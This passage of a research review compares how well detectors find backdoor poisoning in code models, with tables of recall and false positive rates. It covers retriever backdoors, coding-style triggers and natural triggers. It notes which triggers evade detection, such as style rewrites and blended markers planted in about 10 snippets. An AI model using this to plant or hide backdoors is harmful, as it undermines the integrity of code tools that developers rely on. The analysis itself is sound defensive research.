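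Clone detection is the clearest case where a label did not help. Spectral signatures found none of the poison from three of the five attacks. Activation clustering found none from one attack while flagging 49% of the clean examples, probably because k-means split the "not a clone" class into two natural halves and all the poison fell in the half that the detector kept. Against the other four attacks, its recall was at most 1.4 percentage points above its false positive rate.

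The label may have helped so little partly because these tasks have only two classes. If the classes are equally large and 1% of the data is poisoned, the poisoned examples make up about 2% of the target class, compared with about 9% if there were ten classes. The gap that guarantees separability in the lemma of Tran and colleagues falls from 24σ to 17σ with two classes, but to 8σ with ten. A weaker form of the missing-class view could therefore still be true, in which a label helps only if it narrows the search enough.

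The contradiction between content and label may also have been weak on defect detection. Even when trained on clean data, CodeBERT classified only 63.5% of test examples correctly, so a defective function labeled "not defective" would hardly have stood out. But the same model reached an F1 of 98.7% on clone detection, where the detectors did even worse.

In the repair results, activation clustering caught nearly all the poison from two attacks but at most a third from the other three, even though the poisoned examples had the same output in all five. The results are therefore weak evidence that a fixed output can replace the label. The detector also flagged 30% to 33% of the clean examples in every case, so it may have found much the same natural split each time, with nearly all the poison falling on the flagged side in two cases. Even in those two, only about 3% of the flagged examples would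 be poisoned at the 1% poisoning rate.

### Search results and retrieved code

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* tests a different ranking task. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model called a retriever searches a collection of code for relevant examples, which a second model uses to write new code. The attacker supplies a retriever that ranks code with a hidden marker higher whenever the query contains a certain common word, and plants vulnerable code with that marker in the collection.

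The study compared two earlier attacks, which use conspicuous markers, with a new attack whose markers blend into vulnerable code. It used a retriever based on CodeBERT and a clean collection of about 22,000 Python functions. The table gives the recall of three detectors for each target word.

| Trigger | Target word | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
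| Inserted code that never runs | given | 91% | 2% | 69% |
| | file | 95% | 7% | 100% |
| | get | 61% | 15% | 100% |
| Changed function or variable name | given | 82% | 4% | 69% |
| | file | 78% | 4% | 100% |
| | get | 72% | 6% | 100% |
| Blended marker | given | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| | file | 55% | 0% | 70% |
| | get | 75% | 0% | 55% |

Activation clustering seems to work well here without any class label, but the study reports no false positive rates. A recall of 65% means little if the detector also flags 65% of clean code. KillBadCode may have done this with the blended markers, since it never identified the markers themselves and caught poisoned snippets only because they also contained harmless tokens it had wrongly flagged.

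The blended attack also used far fewer planted snippets. With only 10, all three attacks were effectively undetectable, according to the study. The researchers then planted more snippets for the two older attacks until they worked about as well as the blended one. The published percentages are consistent with 45 planted snippets for "given" and 323 for each of the other two words, or about 0.2% and 1.4% of the collection. The blended attack's figures are consistent with 10 snippets per test, or 0.05%. The older attacks could therefore have been easier to detect because they used more planted snippets, as well as because their markers were more conspicuous.

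The planted code also came from a different dataset, a collection of known vulnerabilities in real projects. Clustering could have picked up differences between the two datasets that had nothing to do with the backdoor.

These differences may explain why activation clustering had much higher recall in the retrieval study than in the search experiments of Sun and colleagues. With "file" as the target word and a changed name as the trigger, recall was 78% in the retrieval study and 12% to 22% in the search experiments. Both used CodeBERT, and the output in both was a ranking.

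### Coding style as a trigger

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the trigger matters. Its attack rewrites a common construction in a rarer style that does the same thing, without adding anything to the code. The paper compares this attack with three others that insert code or change names.

They tested the detectors on the code models CodeT5 and StarCoder (3 billion parameters), with 10% of the data poisoned. They also asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out the poisoned examples, and took the majority vote in each group. The first column shows the share of poisoned examples that the two groups found, and the others show recall and then the false positive rate.

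| Trigger | People | Activation clustering, CodeT5 | Spectral signatures, CodeT5 | Activation clustering, StarCoder | Spectral signatures, StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted code that never runs | 92–100% | 40% / 26% | 44% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 23% / 4% |
| Names chosen to suit the surrounding code | 58–75% | 45% / 0% | 82% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 44% / 6% |
| Fragment added to existing names | 50–67% | 99% / 0.2% | 66% / 2% | 77% / 22% | 36% / 4% |
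| Coding style | 42–50% | 16% / 23% | 19% / 4% | 48% / 26% | 30% / 3% |

Ye and colleagues don't say which task these detector results come from, but it was probably defect detection. All eight recall figures for the second trigger, including those for two detectors not in the table, equal a whole number divided by 273, which is about a tenth of the 2,732 examples in the defect detection test set.

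If so, this comparison nearly isolates the effect of the trigger, because the task, output and poisoning rate stayed the same. The style backdoors were almost as strong as the others, with attack success rates of 95.5% on CodeT5 and 96.5% on StarCoder, compared with over 99%. But on style triggers, activation clustering did worse than chance with CodeT5, and with StarCoder it did much worse than on the other triggers.

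Two newer detectors showed the same pattern. BadActs looks for activations outside the range of clean examples, and DAN measures how far an example lies from clean ones in the model's intermediate layers. On StarCoder, they caught 45% to 62% of examples with inserted or renamed triggers but only 2% to 3% of examples with style triggers. They also flagged about 5% of clean examples, so they did slightly worse than chance on style triggers.

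These results support the idea that detection depends on the trigger, and a missing class doesn't easily explain them. But triggers that are easy for people to spot aren't always easy for a detector to find. People found nearly all the inserted dead code, while spectral signatures on StarCoder found less of it than of the style triggers. Names with an added fragment were fairly hard for people to spot, yet activation clustering caught 99% of them on CodeT5.

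A style trigger must also be fairly rare to work. In tests on CodeBERT, average attack success fell below 50% when 60% of the clean examples contained the trigger pattern. A defender could therefore look for unusual styles directly, although clean code contains many rare styles too.

Ye and colleagues also tried removing triggers without first finding the poisoned examples. For each attack, they had ten language models rewrite 100 poisoned examples in a standard style. This disrupted 78% to 100% of the inserted or renamed triggers, depending on the model and attack, but only 48% to 77% of the style triggers.

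Enforcing one fixed style worked only if the rule happened to cover the trigger. At 5% poison, such a rule reduced attack success from 89% to 7%, while an unrelated rule left it at 89%. A rule that imposed the trigger style on all the code raised attack success to 99%.

Neither method needs a label or a known output. However, the trigger in code completion is often a working line of code, which restyling might not remove.

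### Triggers that nobody planted

The natural-backdoor study by Chen and colleagues helps explain why a trigger's appearance is a poor guide to whether detectors will find it. The researchers trained models on clean data, then searched for changes to variable or function names that would push the output toward a chosen target. In one defect detection example, the trigger was a name made of five words, which looks odder than many planted triggers.

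They also measured how far triggers moved CodeBERT's representations of 1,000 functions from the defect detection dataset. For a planted trigger in a backdoored model, the average distance was 0.34 in the first layer and 1.08 in the seventh. It then jumped to 6.66 in the eighth layer and reached 7.82 in the last. For a natural trigger in a clean model, it rose gradually from 0.97 to 2.82.

The natural trigger caused the larger change in the first seven layers but a much smaller one in the last five. This suggests that detectors respond mainly to what the model has learned to do with a trigger, not to how unusual the trigger looks. It fits Tran and colleagues' explanation that a classifier amplifies the features it relies on. However, the smaller change in the last five layers may only reflect that the natural backdoors were much weaker.

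The researchers then applied several defenses, retrained the models where necessary and tested the same triggers again. The table shows attack success before and after activation clustering filtered the training data. For search, it gives the average position of code containing the trigger as a percentage of the ranked list, so a higher figure means a weaker attack.

| Task | Measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
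|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Attack success | 37.7% → 23.6% | 6.4% → 11.9% | 68.1% → 28.7% |
| Code search | Position in ranking | 27.2% → 34.3% | 28.1% → 30.8% | 26.5% → 32.2% |
| Summarization | Attack success | 8.3% → 12.6% | 16.0% → 17.2% | 3.0% → 5.4% |
| Code repair | Attack success | 5.9% → 2.7% | 3.1% → 1.5% | 2.3% → 2.2% |

Whether filtering helps doesn't depend on the type of output. Filtering weakened the triggers for all three models on search and repair, which have no classes, but strengthened them for one model on defect detection, which has classes. On summarization, it made all three models somewhat more vulnerable.

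These changes don't measure recall, because the training data contained no planted examples to find. They also may not come from removing the right data. Retraining alone probably doesn't explain the drop for CodeBERT on defect detection, since attack success stayed near 40% when the researchers changed the training settings. But deleting the same amount of data at random might have had a similar effect, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

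The other defenses were also inconsistent on defect detection. KillBadCode raised attack success on CodeBERT from 37.7% to 43.6%. CodePurify, which removes suspicious tokens from the input, reduced attack success to 15.4% on CodeBERT but left it at 29.1% on UniXcoder. Retraining the model to ignore the triggers was the most reliable method. It left average attack success at 3.5% or less on defect detection, summarization and repair, but it requires finding the triggers first.

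### Results by type of output

The table below compares studies that planted poisoned examples. Each result lists recall, then the false positive rate. A dash marks a result that is missing or too unstable to summarize. Ranges cover different attacks, models or settings.

| Task and study | Output | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
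| Defect detection, Sun and colleagues | Two classes | Inserted or renamed tokens | 1% | 27% / 26% | 26% / 13% |
| Clone detection, Sun and colleagues | Two classes | Inserted or renamed tokens | 1% | 23% / 34% | 1% / 3% |
| Probably defect detection, Ye and colleagues | Two classes | Inserted or renamed tokens | 10% | 40–100% / 0–26% | 23–82% / 2–6% |
| Probably defect detection, Ye and colleagues | Two classes | Coding style | 10% | 16–48% / 23–26% | 19–30% / 3–4% |
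| Code search, Sun and colleagues | Ranking | Inserted or renamed tokens | 1% | 17% / 27% | 7% / 9% |
| Retrieval, the retrieval study | Ranking | Conspicuous marker | About 0.2–1.4% | 61–95% / – | 2–15% / – |
| Retrieval, the retrieval study | Ranking | Blended marker | About 0.05% | 55–75% / – | 0% / – |
| Function naming, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi | Fixed name | Inserted code | 5% | – | 100% / 3% |
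| Code repair, Sun and colleagues | Fixed program | Inserted or renamed tokens | 1% | 55% / 31% | 1% / 3% |
| Code from descriptions, Improta | Open-ended code | None inserted | 5–20% | – | 2–28% / about 10% |

The function-naming result is for the model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, and it uses the modified version of spectral signatures.

Output type explains little of this variation. Spectral recall ranges from 1% to 82% on tasks with two classes and from 1% to 100% on tasks with a fixed output. Clone detection shows that a label is not enough for backdoor detection to succeed, and function naming shows that a label isn't necessary.

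Defenses also get mixed results on code summarization, even when every poisoned example has the same output sentence. In tests by Le and colleagues, the best defense settings stopped some attacks completely but hardly affected another. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* cites an earlier experiment in which activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of the poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

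A visible trigger isn't enough on its own either, since every attack by Sun and colleagues had one. But changing the trigger made a large difference in Ye and colleagues' experiments, which probably used the same type of output throughout.

The amount of poison may matter as much as the trigger. On defect detection with inserted or renamed tokens, activation clustering's recall averaged 27% at a poisoning rate of 1% and was at least 40% for every attack at 10%. The two results also used different models, so the higher poisoning rate may not be the only cause of the improvement. More poison doesn't always improve detection, as the failures on style triggers and Improta's results at 20% show.

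The studies also used different representations and rules for what to remove. Some applied their detectors to training data, and another to a search collection. The retrieval results are especially hard to compare because false positive rates are missing, and the averages don't establish whether the same detector would work on a new attack.

Code completion combines several of these difficulties, so it is hard to tell why a defense fails there. For example, when the spectral filter of Rubel and colleagues failed on data without near-copies, the cause could have been the lack of a class, the trigger, or averaging over long files.

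Separating these causes would require a single experiment that varies both the output and the trigger while keeping the model, the data and the amount of poison the same. Sun and colleagues varied the task but always used inserted or renamed triggers. Ye and colleagues varied the trigger, but their tests on CodeT5 and StarCoder probably used only a two-class task. Neither group tested the detectors on open-ended code completion.
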